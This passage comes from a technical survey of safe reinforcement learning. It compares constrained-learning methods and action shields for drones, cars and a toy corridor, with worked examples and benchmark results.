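where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose for ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 · ε, so even ε = 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, and the bound rules out nothing.

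The practical algorithm also replaces both conditions with simpler approximations. To leave a margin for the errors, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Ray and colleagues omitted this predictor, and CPO exceeded the limit in almost every Safety Gym environment. They attribute the violations to approximation errors in harder tasks. The missing margin may have contributed, though Achiam and colleagues had found CPO close to its limit even without the predictor.

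*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), or FOCOPS, avoids CPO's expensive matrix calculations by splitting the update in two. It first finds the best new action probabilities without asking whether a network can represent them:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp[(A(s, a) − ν · A_C(s, a))/τ].

Here ν is the weight on cost, and a larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities. Suppose a drone is currently equally likely to choose a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and the detour has −1 and −0.5. With ν = 4 and τ = 2, the target probability of the shortcut falls from 50% to 27%. FOCOPS has an approximate upper bound on violations throughout training, but the network may not match its target exactly.

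*CSPO* describes C-TRPO, a method that builds the constraint into its measure of distance between policies, so updates become more conservative near the limit. If the current policy is unsafe, C-TRPO switches to reducing cost.

### Penalising only the excess, or switching goals

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) keeps PPO's simple updates and replaces the multiplier with a penalty that applies only above the limit. In simplified form, it maximises

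J(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d).

This penalty can select the best policy in the three-route problem, which a fixed penalty on all cost could not. If the drone goes straight on a share q of flights, its return is 30 + 12q and its average cost is 3q. Flying straight more often incurs no penalty up to q = 1/3. Above that, raising q adds 12 to the return and 3κ to the penalty per unit of q, so any κ above 4 makes q = 1/3 the best choice. This threshold of 4 equals the ideal multiplier found earlier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that a finite κ is enough to give the same solution as the constrained problem.

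The designer does not know the penalty threshold in advance. The proof concerns the best policy and provides little information about the policies the agent follows during training. *CRAX* describes P3O as progressively raising the penalty while the agent breaks the limit.

*CRPO* (2020) has neither a multiplier nor a penalty weight. Before each update, it compares the estimated cost with the limit:

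- If the cost is within the limit, it takes a step that increases the return and ignores the cost.
- If the cost is too high, it takes a step that reduces the cost and ignores the return.

With several constraints, CRPO reduces one that the agent is currently violating. Almost any policy-learning algorithm can perform the updates, and there is no multiplier step size to tune. CRPO is proven to converge, but it responds only after the cost has crossed the limit. If the limit is 25, the agent trains only on the task when its estimated cost is 24, and only on reducing cost when the estimate is 26. Since the estimate comes from a limited number of episodes, noise alone can determine which of the two it does.

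### A budget that the agent can see

All the methods so far control an average over episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep the total within the limit on every episode, by adding the remaining budget z to the agent's state. Without discounting, the rule is

z_0 = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

The agent earns its normal reward until its remaining budget, z, becomes negative, and then receives a poor fixed reward instead. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train the policy, because the reward now penalizes exceeding the limit. The agent can take more risks with 20 units of budget left than with 1.

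In the three-route problem with one permitted step, a straight flight would take z from 1 to −2, so the corner route is best. It was also best under the cap on each flight's total cost.

The difference shows up in rare, high-cost episodes. On a Safety Gym task, *Saute RL* reports that PID-Lagrangian had an average cost of 13.7 during training and a 99th-percentile cost of 83, while Sauté had an average of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of 0. At most about 1% of Sauté's episodes therefore had any cost, but the average cost of those episodes must have been at least 22. Sauté's guarantee applies to the ideal policy for the modified task, so an agent that is still learning can far exceed its budget.

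### Predicting the worst moment

For a hard constraint, the agent only needs to know whether a violation lies ahead, and a sum of future costs contains more than that. Reachability-based learning trains a critic to predict the worst future moment instead. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, give each step a safety value c that is positive when the agent is safe and negative during a violation, like a signed distance to the nearest obstacle. Their critic estimates the expected minimum of all present and future values:

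Q_C(s, a) = E[min over t ≥ 0 of c_t].

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected return among those with Q_C above 0. The designer doesn't have to choose a cost limit, and 0 has the same meaning in every task.

The critic learns by comparing each step with its own prediction for the next one. Its training target is

γ_C · min(c_t, Q_C at the next step) + (1 − γ_C) · c_t.

The discount factor γ_C determines how far ahead the critic can detect danger. In the example below, a drone clips an obstacle at step 3, then moves away and stays at 0.4.

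| Step | Safety value now | Worst value from here on | Critic with γ_C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.070 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

With a discount factor of γ_C = 0.9, the critic classifies the drone as safe at step 0, three steps before the collision. Manganaris and colleagues therefore raise γ_C gradually towards 1 during training. Starting at 1 would make learning unstable, since their proof relies on the discount to make the estimates converge.

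This critic was compared with one that predicts summed costs, which was given the best of four cost limits. On tasks with safety constraints, the average success rate was 75% with the critic that predicts the minimum and 5% with the one that predicts the sum. The comparison covers one algorithm and three simulated robots, so it does not show that summed costs fail in general.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and conclude that the final policy never violates the constraint if that is possible. But the critic averages over random outcomes. If an action leads to a minimum of 0.5 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, its expected minimum is 0.4, so the agent may choose it despite a 10% risk of collision. A positive value rules out violations only if the outcome is certain. Cheng and colleagues warn that, in reachability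 methods, the largest set of safe states is usually unknown, and an agent that underestimates it will be too cautious.

### Keeping track of an ordered task

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL) combines the reachability critic with an automaton built from a temporal logic formula. In one test task, the robot must reach two goals in order and avoid a zone until it reaches the first, much as a drone might have to stay out of an airspace until it has checked in.

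ACQL uses the automaton's transitions to set the agent's current safety constraint and subgoals. The constraint is to avoid transitions to states from which the task can no longer succeed. The other transitions give the subgoals, which are the steps the agent must take to make progress. The agent observes these subgoals as well as the automaton's state, which it would observe in any product MDP.

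The reward is 1 only while the agent is near the final goal, which an agent exploring at random might never find. ACQL therefore relabels failed attempts. If the drone aims for one corner and ends up in another, the algorithm stores the flight as a successful example of reaching the second corner. Without relabelling, the average success rate across tasks fell from 92% to 13%.

The robots in these experiments could pass through the zones, so they could learn to stay out only from the safety signal. Two competing methods responded to violations by ending the episode or subtracting 1,000 points, and neither reliably kept the robots out.

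### What the methods guarantee

The next table separates guarantees for the policies used during training from those for the final policy. All entries depend on the underlying theory's assumptions, such as accurate estimates.

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian | None for any single policy | Average cost within the limit, if training converges |
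| CPO | Bounded excess after each normal update | The same bound |
| FOCOPS | Approximate bound on the excess | The same bound |
| P3O | None for any single policy | Solution of the constrained problem, if κ is large enough |
| CRPO | A step to reduce cost whenever the estimate is too high | Convergence to a policy that approximately keeps the limit |
| Sauté | None | Total within the budget on every episode, if the policy is optimal |
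| ACQL | None, as exploration includes random actions | No avoidable violation, if outcomes are certain |

### Fences, obstacles and deadlines

A cost-based method treats a geofence and an obstacle the same way, because each affects training only through the cost. An operator who considers collisions worse than fence crossings needs to give collisions a separate cost and limit. The Lagrangian method then keeps one multiplier per limit, and P3O and CRPO also accept several constraints. The reachability critic needs a signed distance to the fence or obstacle, which signals danger before contact.

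A deadline is harder to learn because an untrained agent violates it by default. A hovering drone already satisfies a fence or obstacle constraint and only has to learn to do its task without breaking it, but it misses every deadline. If each late flight has a cost of 1, an untrained agent has a cost of 1 in every episode, so the cost-reducing updates in CPO and CRPO have no lower-cost flights to learn from. The agent first has to learn to reach the pad from the reward for approaching it, but CRPO doesn't use that reward while the cost is too high.

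The size of the cost also affects how quickly the multiplier grows. With a limit of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier for a drone that is always late rises by only 0.0099 per update. It takes about 100 updates to reach 1, compared with three for the drone whose cost stays at 60, so a deadline needs a much larger step size than a fence.

With Sauté, if every step before landing costs 1 and the budget is 1,800, the remaining budget is also the number of steps left, so the agent doesn't need a separate step counter. The other cost-based methods need one in the observation. Fence violations would need a second budget. ACQL could in principle treat running out of time as a transition to avoid, but its automaton would need a state for every step, and Manganaris and colleagues tested only tasks specified with "eventually".

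### Learning about a hazard by entering it

Constrained-learning methods need no model, but the agent learns what is forbidden by doing it. Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car robots for 10 million steps. Even a run that kept exactly to the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 throughout would contain 250,000 of them.

A single violation is not enough to teach PPO-Lagrangian to keep avoiding a hazard, because the method discards each batch of experience after using it. Once the agent stops entering the hazard, new batches contain no examples of the cost of doing so, and the cost critic's predictions of that cost can become less accurate. The multiplier also falls because the cost is below the limit. Both changes weaken the agent's incentive to stay out. Ray and colleagues conclude that methods that learn without a model or stored experience must keep encountering unsafe events to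 learn about them.

ACQL stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly, so its critic can learn from a single collision many times. But an agent with no model and no prior data must still collide once, or at least come close enough for its safety signal to measure, before it can learn to avoid collisions.

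## How does a shield stop an unsafe action?

A shield is meant to prevent even the first collision, so it can't depend on the agent learning about a hazard by entering it or coming close, as constrained learning does. Someone has to supply the knowledge that the agent would otherwise gain from experience, such as a model of how the vehicle moves, a trusted controller, or rules about which actions are dangerous. The shield's safety guarantee depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

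### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by what they do to the agent's action. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose any action, then substitutes a different one if the choice is unsafe. Projection also replaces an unsafe choice, but with the safe action closest to it.

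When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a policy picks left, straight and right with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and left is unsafe, straight rises to 60% and right to 40%.

Continuous actions are harder to mask. Suppose a car near a fence can choose any acceleration from −4 to 4 m/s², but only values from −4 to 1 are safe, and the policy proposes 3.

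| Method | Acceleration used | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by rescaling | 0.75 | Keeps the shape of the policy's distribution |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Anything from −4 to 1 | Spreads unsafe choices evenly over the safe range |
| Replacement by a failsafe | −4 (full braking) | Tries the failsafe unusually often |
| Projection | 1 | Tries the edge of the safe range unusually often |

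Krasowski and colleagues use a rescaling formula that shrinks the full range to a smaller one with the same centre. The largest safe range centred on 0 runs from −1 to 1, so the car can no longer brake or accelerate hard. They acknowledge that this can make the agent overcautious.

Masking also requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions, and a shield that can find enough of them at every step. Replacement is simpler because the shield only needs to check one action and have one safe alternative. Replacement also performed best on average when Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor.

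Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "turn left" or "stop". One common technique uses a control barrier function, which turns a limit on the vehicle's state into a limit on its action. For a drone that can set its speed directly, the rule might limit its approach speed in metres per second to half its distance from the fence in metres. At 10 m from the fence, the shield would cut a proposed 8 m/s to 5 m/s, and at 2 m the limit would be 1 m/s. The technique works best when the equations of motion are known, and a suitable function is hard to find when obstacles are moving.

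### Which action should the agent learn from?

When a shield changes an action, the learning algorithm must credit the reward to either the action the agent proposed or the shield's replacement. Suppose a drone proposes to fly east, the shield sends it north, and it earns 5 points. Recording "north, 5 points" describes what happened, but algorithms such as PPO are designed to learn from actions that their own policy chose. Recording "east, 5 points" meets that requirement but doesn't discourage the agent from proposing east again.

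Penalizing the agent each time the shield intervenes gives it a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and this improved training in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues. The agent may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whichever reward the agent receives. In their version, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

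### A shield for the corridor

The corridor with five cells is small enough to build a complete shield by hand. Cell 0 is the hazard, cell 4 is the goal, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. There are four steps:

1. Write down a model of the states, actions and transition probabilities. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, which for a drone may include the temperature and even its destination.
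2. State the requirement, here that the agent does not enter cell 0 within three steps.
3. Compute each action's risk, the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible.
4. Choose a threshold and block every action whose risk exceeds it.

The risk of action a in state s is Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P_2(s′), where P_2 is the lowest probability of a violation in the two steps that remain. That probability is 0.1 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 3. In cell 2, moving towards the goal therefore has a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while moving away has a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. A threshold of 0.05 gives the following shield:

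| Cell | Risk towards the goal | Risk away from the goal | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Both |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Towards the goal |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.901 | None |

An agent can still slip into cell 1, where both moves exceed the threshold. The shield must allow one of them because the agent cannot stand still in this model. TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's software, falls back to the action with the lowest risk, which is to move towards the goal.

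A relative threshold compares the actions' risks with each other, so it always leaves at least one action. For example, the shield could permit any action with at most five times the lowest available risk. In cell 1, this blocks the move away from the goal, which is about eight times as risky as the other move. But it also blocks that move in cell 3, where its risk is only 0.009, because the other move has only a ninth of that risk. A relative threshold can therefore restrict the agent even where there is hardly any danger.

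TempestPy computes all the risks once, before training, and looks them up at each step. The user must supply a function that converts the agent's observation into a state of the model. If this function places a drone in the wrong cell, the shield will apply the wrong risks, even if the calculation was accurate. The models that MiniGridSafe exports avoid this problem.

### Small risks that add up

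The threshold of 0.05 applies to each decision, so the total risk can be higher. Suppose an agent starts in cell 2 and moves away from the goal whenever the shield permits it, which is only in cell 3. In cell 2 the shield forces it toward the goal, so it moves back and forth between the two cells until a slip takes it to the goal or a series of slips takes it into the hazard. Its probability of ending in the hazard is 10%, twice the threshold, even though the shield works as designed. An agent that always heads for the goal has a risk of only 1.2%.

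The safety-level method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits this total. With an overall limit of 5%, an agent in cell 2 may not choose to move away from the goal with certainty, because the lowest total risk after that choice is 10%. The lowest total risk after the other move is 1.2%, so the agent may move away with probability 43% if it chooses the other move the rest of the time and then acts as safely as possible, since 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 1.2% is about 5%. The shield therefore restricts the probability of each action as well as which actions the agent may choose.

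This method needs an upper bound on each state's lowest possible risk. The corridor recursion approaches the true value from below, so a shield that stopped the calculation early would underestimate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that also compute an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

### Assuming the worst

If nobody knows the probabilities, or no violation is acceptable, the shield can treat the environment as an opponent. Alshiekh and colleagues compute this kind of shield by solving a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The calculation works backwards:

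1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to add.

The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can always stay safe. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the agent in this region, and blocks all others. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation if the model is right, and that no shield with the same model could block fewer actions without losing this guarantee.

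One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. The tank is not yet close to overflowing at that level, but once the valve is open it may be too late to prevent an overflow.

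In the corridor, this calculation marks every cell except the goal as dangerous. Any move from cell 1 can end in the hazard, any move from cell 2 can end in cell 1, and any move from cell 3 can end in cell 2. Three slips in a row are unlikely, but the calculation assumes the worst case, so no shield can give an absolute guarantee.

Adding a "stay" action that never slips makes all three cells safe. The shield then permits any move in cells 2 and 3, because the agent can stop wherever it lands. In cell 1, the shield permits only "stay", since either move could end in the hazard, so an agent that slips into cell 1 is safe but can never leave.

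The model must include everything the environment might do. If the environment does something else, the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that a shield can prevent a state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera recognises the object in the way.

### Braking in time

A drone or car with continuous position and speed has too many states to list, so model predictive shielding checks whether an action is safe only from the current state. Before each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated vehicle reaches a safe resting state without a violation, the shield permits the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

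Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s², and chooses an action ten times per second. It needs 25 m to stop. Coasting for one step before braking raises this to 26 m, and accelerating for one step raises it to 27 m. If an obstacle is 26.5 m ahead, the shield permits coasting and blocks acceleration.

The guarantee follows by induction. The shield permits an action only if the backup policy can bring the vehicle to safety afterwards. If the shield rejects the next action, the vehicle can follow the backup plan the shield has already checked. The guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts in a recoverable state and the simulation matches reality.

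A check with too short a horizon can miss a crash that braking cannot prevent. If the obstacle is 20 m away, a two-second check detects no collision because the braking car travels only 16 m in that time. The car still hits the obstacle after about 2.8 seconds, at 4.5 m/s. A check that only tests for violations therefore has to cover the five seconds the car needs to stop.

With the same two-second horizon, model predictive shielding would reject the situation, because the car would still be moving at 6 m/s after two seconds of braking. It would also limit the car to about 4 m/s even on an empty road, because the car could not stop from a higher speed in two seconds.

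Projection can use a similar test. The shield searches for the closest action to the agent's choice that can begin a sequence leading to an invariant set. If it finds none, it continues with the plan from the previous step. Krasowski and colleagues point out that moving obstacles can make this set change over time, and they know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee when it does.

### Recovering without giving up the task

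A simple backup policy often brakes or retreats when it could steer around the obstacle. In the rotating-gate tasks by Banerjee and colleagues, the backup policy often pushed the agent back out of the first gate. As training continued, the learned policy took a more direct path to the goal, so the shield often intervened more.

Their dynamic version of the shield runs the same recovery test but uses a planner to choose the replacement action. The planner searches for a sequence a_0, …, a_n that maximises

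Σ γ^i · r(s_i, a_i) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n),

where the sum covers the first n steps and Q is the agent's learned estimate of the return from then on. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by the original backup policy. The vehicle carries out only the first action and then repeats the test. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over as before.

For example, a drone may be able to pass a crane on either side. If a restricted area lies behind the crane on the left side, beyond the range of the plan, the learned estimate can favour passing on the right. The estimate is unreliable early in training, so the planner may choose a poor route, but the recovery test still keeps the drone safe.

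When the shield intervenes, the algorithm stores the rejected action with a large penalty and the planner's action with the reward it earned. The agent learns from both, and as it learns to imitate good recoveries, the shield has to intervene less often.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given enough search, the expected loss from using planned recoveries instead of the best possible actions has a bound proportional to γ^n, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. But with γ = 0.99, planning five more steps reduces the bound by only 5%. Their experiments used five-step plans, and a one-step plan did not work.

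Planning also took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened. A car at 10 m/s travels 4 m in that time. The software was unoptimised and ran on a single processor core, so it could run faster, but a physical vehicle would have to include the delay in its stopping distance.

### Learning how the vehicle moves

Banerjee and colleagues assume an exact model without randomness. The recovery-based shield by Goodall and Belardinelli learns the model while the agent trains, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts how the state will change and how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is large where the agent has little experience and shrinks as it collects more data.

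The shield checks the whole range of likely outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that a braking car will stop after 24 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A 99.99% interval extends about 3.9 standard deviations either way, so the car might need 25.2 m, and the shield would reject the action if there were an obstacle at 25 m. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.2 m, the upper end of the interval would be 24.8 m, and the shield would permit the action.

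Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of any violation stays within the chosen budget once the model is properly calibrated. The designer has to supply a backup policy and an invariant set that the agent never leaves under that policy, and the agent has to start inside the set. The proof also assumes that the motion is smooth and that disturbances have a known bound. The recovery horizon N affects how strict the shield is and how long each check takes, but it doesn't change the bound on the probability of a violation.

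In this shield, the backup policy is a linear controller, which corrects the vehicle in proportion to its distance from a stable resting state. This makes an invariant set easier to compute. The set covers only part of the region where the vehicle could stay safe, so the shield also permits recoverable states outside it. Otherwise, a drone might have to stay close to a single hovering position.

### Rules instead of a model

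Some shields replace the model with rules about individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduces a shield that gives each action a probability of being safe instead of labeling it safe or unsafe. The shield computes these probabilities from logical rules and uncertain facts, such as a sensor's estimate that there is a pedestrian ahead. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's probability of being safe, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

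Suppose an agent wants to drive ahead with probability 70%, turn right with probability 20% and stop with probability 10%.

| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 70% | 0.1 | 20% |
| Right | 20% | 0.9 | 51% |
| Stop | 10% | 1 | 29% |

This shield lowers the probability of an unsafe action from 65% to 23%. It doesn't rule out unsafe actions, so the agent can still drive ahead. The shield is equivalent to masking only when every probability is 0 or 1. Small changes in the policy cause small changes in the shielded result, so standard algorithms can train the policy through the shield.

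The rules normally cover only the next step. Ascari and colleagues extend the method to options, which are short routines such as "drive to the next crossing". An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. If each of ten steps is safe with probability 0.98, the whole option is safe with probability 0.82. A shield that checked each step separately would calculate a risk of only 0.02 for each one.

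Calculating this directly would require a model of the agent's movements. Instead, a critic learns it from recorded transitions. After each step, its training target is

P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · estimated safety of the rest of the option],

where β is the probability that the option ends in the new state. The estimate does not depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can train in advance on data from any such policy.

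Ascari and colleagues prove that the exact version of this calculation converges if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. They define the options by hand. Their critic does not account for what happens after an option ends, so an option can appear safe even if it leads to a crossing with no safe exit.

### Learned shields with weaker guarantees

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) replaces the hand-written model with one the agent learns. Its experiments show fewer unsafe actions during training, but the approach loses the formal guarantee. If the agent has never flown near a cable, its model may not represent cables as dangerous.

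*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shields the agent without a model of the environment's motion. A critic learns the lowest future cost the agent can expect after each action, and the agent's state includes a budget for this cost. If the policy's planned actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Suppose the remaining budget is 5, the planned actions have an expected cost of 8, and the safest action has an expected cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield chooses the safest action half the time, which brings the expected cost down to 5. The method therefore limits the average cost but does not prevent every violation. The provable limit becomes looser as the critic's errors grow, and these are likely to be largest early in training.

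### Shields built from fixed data

An operator who has recordings of earlier flights but no model can estimate each transition probability from the recordings. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in experiments that shields built as if these estimates were exact can violate the safety requirement.

In the corridor, for example, suppose 100 recorded moves contain only 5 slips, although the true slip probability is 0.1. About 6% of such recordings would contain 5 slips or fewer. If the slip probability is estimated as 5/100 = 0.05, the calculated three-step risk of moving away from the goal in cell 2 is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would permit the move, even though its true risk is 0.09.

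*Robust Shielding* instead learns a robust MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability. The shield must keep the agent safe for all values in these ranges. With 5 slips in 100 moves, a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability is about 0.016 to 0.113. The worst case is a low slip probability on the move into cell 1 and a high one on the move out of it. This gives a risk of 0.11, so the shield blocks the move. In the experiments, the robust shields kept the agent safe. As with other shields, the data only need to cover the probabilities relevant to safety.

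The method can be very restrictive when data are scarce. With only 10 recorded moves and no slips, the interval for the slip probability extends up to about 0.31. Even moving towards the goal from cell 2 then has a worst-case risk of about 0.31 × 0.31 = 0.096, so neither move meets the threshold. A shield based on the direct estimate would use a slip probability of zero and permit both moves.

### Meeting a deadline

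A shield can enforce a deadline by blocking any action that would leave too little time. Suppose the agent in the corridor must always keep at least an 80% chance of reaching the goal in time. In cell 2 with six steps left, it may move away from the goal because its best chance afterwards is 87%. With four steps left, the shield blocks the same move because it would reduce that chance to 75%.

For continuous motion, the signal temporal logic shield by Yüksel and colleagues handles requirements such as regular recharging. One way to check such a requirement is to use their worst-case flight time. In the earlier example, the drone could fly at 10 m/s against gusts of up to 2 m/s, and its charger could drive away at 2 m/s, so in the worst case the gap closes at 6 m/s. The drone can therefore be sure of arriving in time only if its distance from the charger in metres is at most six times the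 number of seconds left.

Suppose the drone is 40 m from the charger with 12 seconds left, and its policy selects an action that would take it farther away. The drone's own speed, a gust behind it and the charger's movement could together add 14 m to the distance in one second. The drone would then be 54 m away with 11 seconds left, which is within the limit of 66 m, so the shield can permit the action. Another second of flying away could take the drone to 68 m when the limit is 60 m, so the shield has to turn it back. From then on the distance shrinks by at least 6 m per second, the rate at which the limit falls, so the drone arrives in time.

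If a requirement has no deadline, there is no point at which the shield must act. For example, if a drone only has to reach its pad eventually, a shield that sends it there now may intervene too early, because the agent might have gone on its own later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests preventing the agent from entering states where success is impossible, such as being far from the pad with an empty battery. This is enough only if the agent keeps exploring and eventually tries the actions that lead to the pad.

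### What each shield needs

The entries assume that the supplied information is correct.

| Shield | What the designer supplies | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Everything that the environment might do | No violations |
| Risk threshold | Transition probabilities relevant to safety | Limited look-ahead risk per action, if a permitted action exists |
| Safety level | Transition probabilities relevant to safety | Limited total probability of a violation |
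| Model predictive, standard or dynamic | Exact model and backup policy | No violations |
| Gaussian process | Backup policy, invariant set and bounds on disturbances | Limited total probability of a violation, once the model is calibrated |
| Robust | Earlier data | Safety for every model within the learned ranges |
| Probabilistic logic | Safety rules and probabilities for uncertain facts | Unsafe actions become less likely |
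| Option shield | The same rules and a set of options | Depends on the learned critic |
| *PROSH* | Cost signal and budget | Limited expected cost, depending on the critic's error |
| Latent | Examples of safe and unsafe states | None |

### When no action is safe

A safety requirement is unrealizable if no policy can meet it under the given model. Some shields can detect this before the agent moves:

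- In a worst-case game, the starting state lies outside the winning region.
- With a limit on total risk, the lowest possible risk from the start exceeds the limit. For an agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor, no limit below 11.1% is possible.
- In model predictive shielding, the starting state fails the recovery test. This result is less conclusive, because a longer horizon or a better backup policy might pass it.

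The designer then has to relax the requirement, improve the vehicle or change the task. In the corridor, an absolute guarantee is impossible, but a 5% limit on total risk is possible from cell 2. Krasowski and colleagues describe another common remedy, which is to exclude unavoidable violations caused by others. Under such a rule, a stopped car does not violate its requirement if another car drives into it.

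An overcautious shield can make an achievable requirement look impossible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule that blocks a risky action entirely because repeating it would exceed the limit. This rule can leave an agent with no permitted action, even though a policy that takes the risk once would be acceptable.

A vehicle can also reach a state with no safe action during operation, after an unlikely slip or because the model was wrong. The shield then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the action with the lowest risk. Choosing the lowest risk works poorly if the model gives different violations the same "unsafe" label. Suppose another aircraft approaches a drone in the corner of its geofence. Staying inside carries a 30% risk of a collision, while leaving is certain to violate the geofence. A fallback that minimises the probability of any violation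 would keep the drone inside, although most operators would rather it left.

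## Which constrained-learning methods do best, and how sure is the ranking?

Without the knowledge that a shield needs, an operator has to choose a constrained-learning method. In the June 2026 experiments in *CRAX*, P3O most often earned the highest reward within the cost limit, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most reliably. But a slightly different scoring rule, or a change to one training setting, would change the ranking.

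Ray and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2019, in the first comparison of this kind. They averaged results over the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, with three training runs per task. PPO-Lagrangian had 24% of plain PPO's return and 3% of PPO's excess cost, the amount above the limit. CPO had 78% of PPO's return and 59% of its excess cost.

### Eight methods on 24 tasks

*CRAX* compares seven safe methods with plain PPO, which ignores costs, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method had ten training runs per task, each lasting 500 million steps and using a different random seed. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policies averaged a cost below 25 per episode, and the safe method with the highest reward won the task.

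| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe at Level 1 | Safe at Level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 38% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Plain PPO | 2 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 38% | 12% | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on only one task, Circle at Level 1, where its cost was 25.3. It rarely won because it often gave up more reward than it needed to stay within the limit. In Goal at Level 2, it had a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a reward of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

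The fixed penalty subtracts 1 from the reward for each unit of cost. This penalty was large enough on seven of the eight tasks at Level 1 but on only two at Level 3.

Some of the wins are weak evidence of safe learning. Plain PPO won Height at Level 1 and Pathway at Level 2 because an agent that ignored the constraint happened to stay within the limit. In Lift at Level 3, a six-legged robot must keep four feet off the ground. P3O won that task with a reward of 0.1, and the other safe methods scored 0.0, so those methods had not learned to walk under the constraint.

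### Why no method wins everywhere

FOCOPS won Push at all three levels. Its Level 1 reward was 64.3, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, the next best safe method. But FOCOPS barely learned to move on the walking tasks. Its reward in Pathway at Level 1 was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. CRPO won Circle at Levels 1 and 2 but exceeded the limit in Velocity at every level.

These differences could come from the constraint or from the robot. In these experiments, the Goal, Circle and Push tasks all use the simple Point robot, while the walking tasks use legged robots, so the results don't show which is responsible. Zhao and colleagues kept the hazards the same and changed the robot. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms but were the safest for legged robots. CPO and a closely related method kept their rewards high on complex robots but became less safe.

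A method's score also depends partly on components unrelated to safety, such as the underlying learning algorithm. *CRAX* combines a Lagrange multiplier with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores and reuses experience. This combination scored 4,988 in Height at Level 1, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both stayed within the limit. In Goal, PPO-Lagrangian scored higher.

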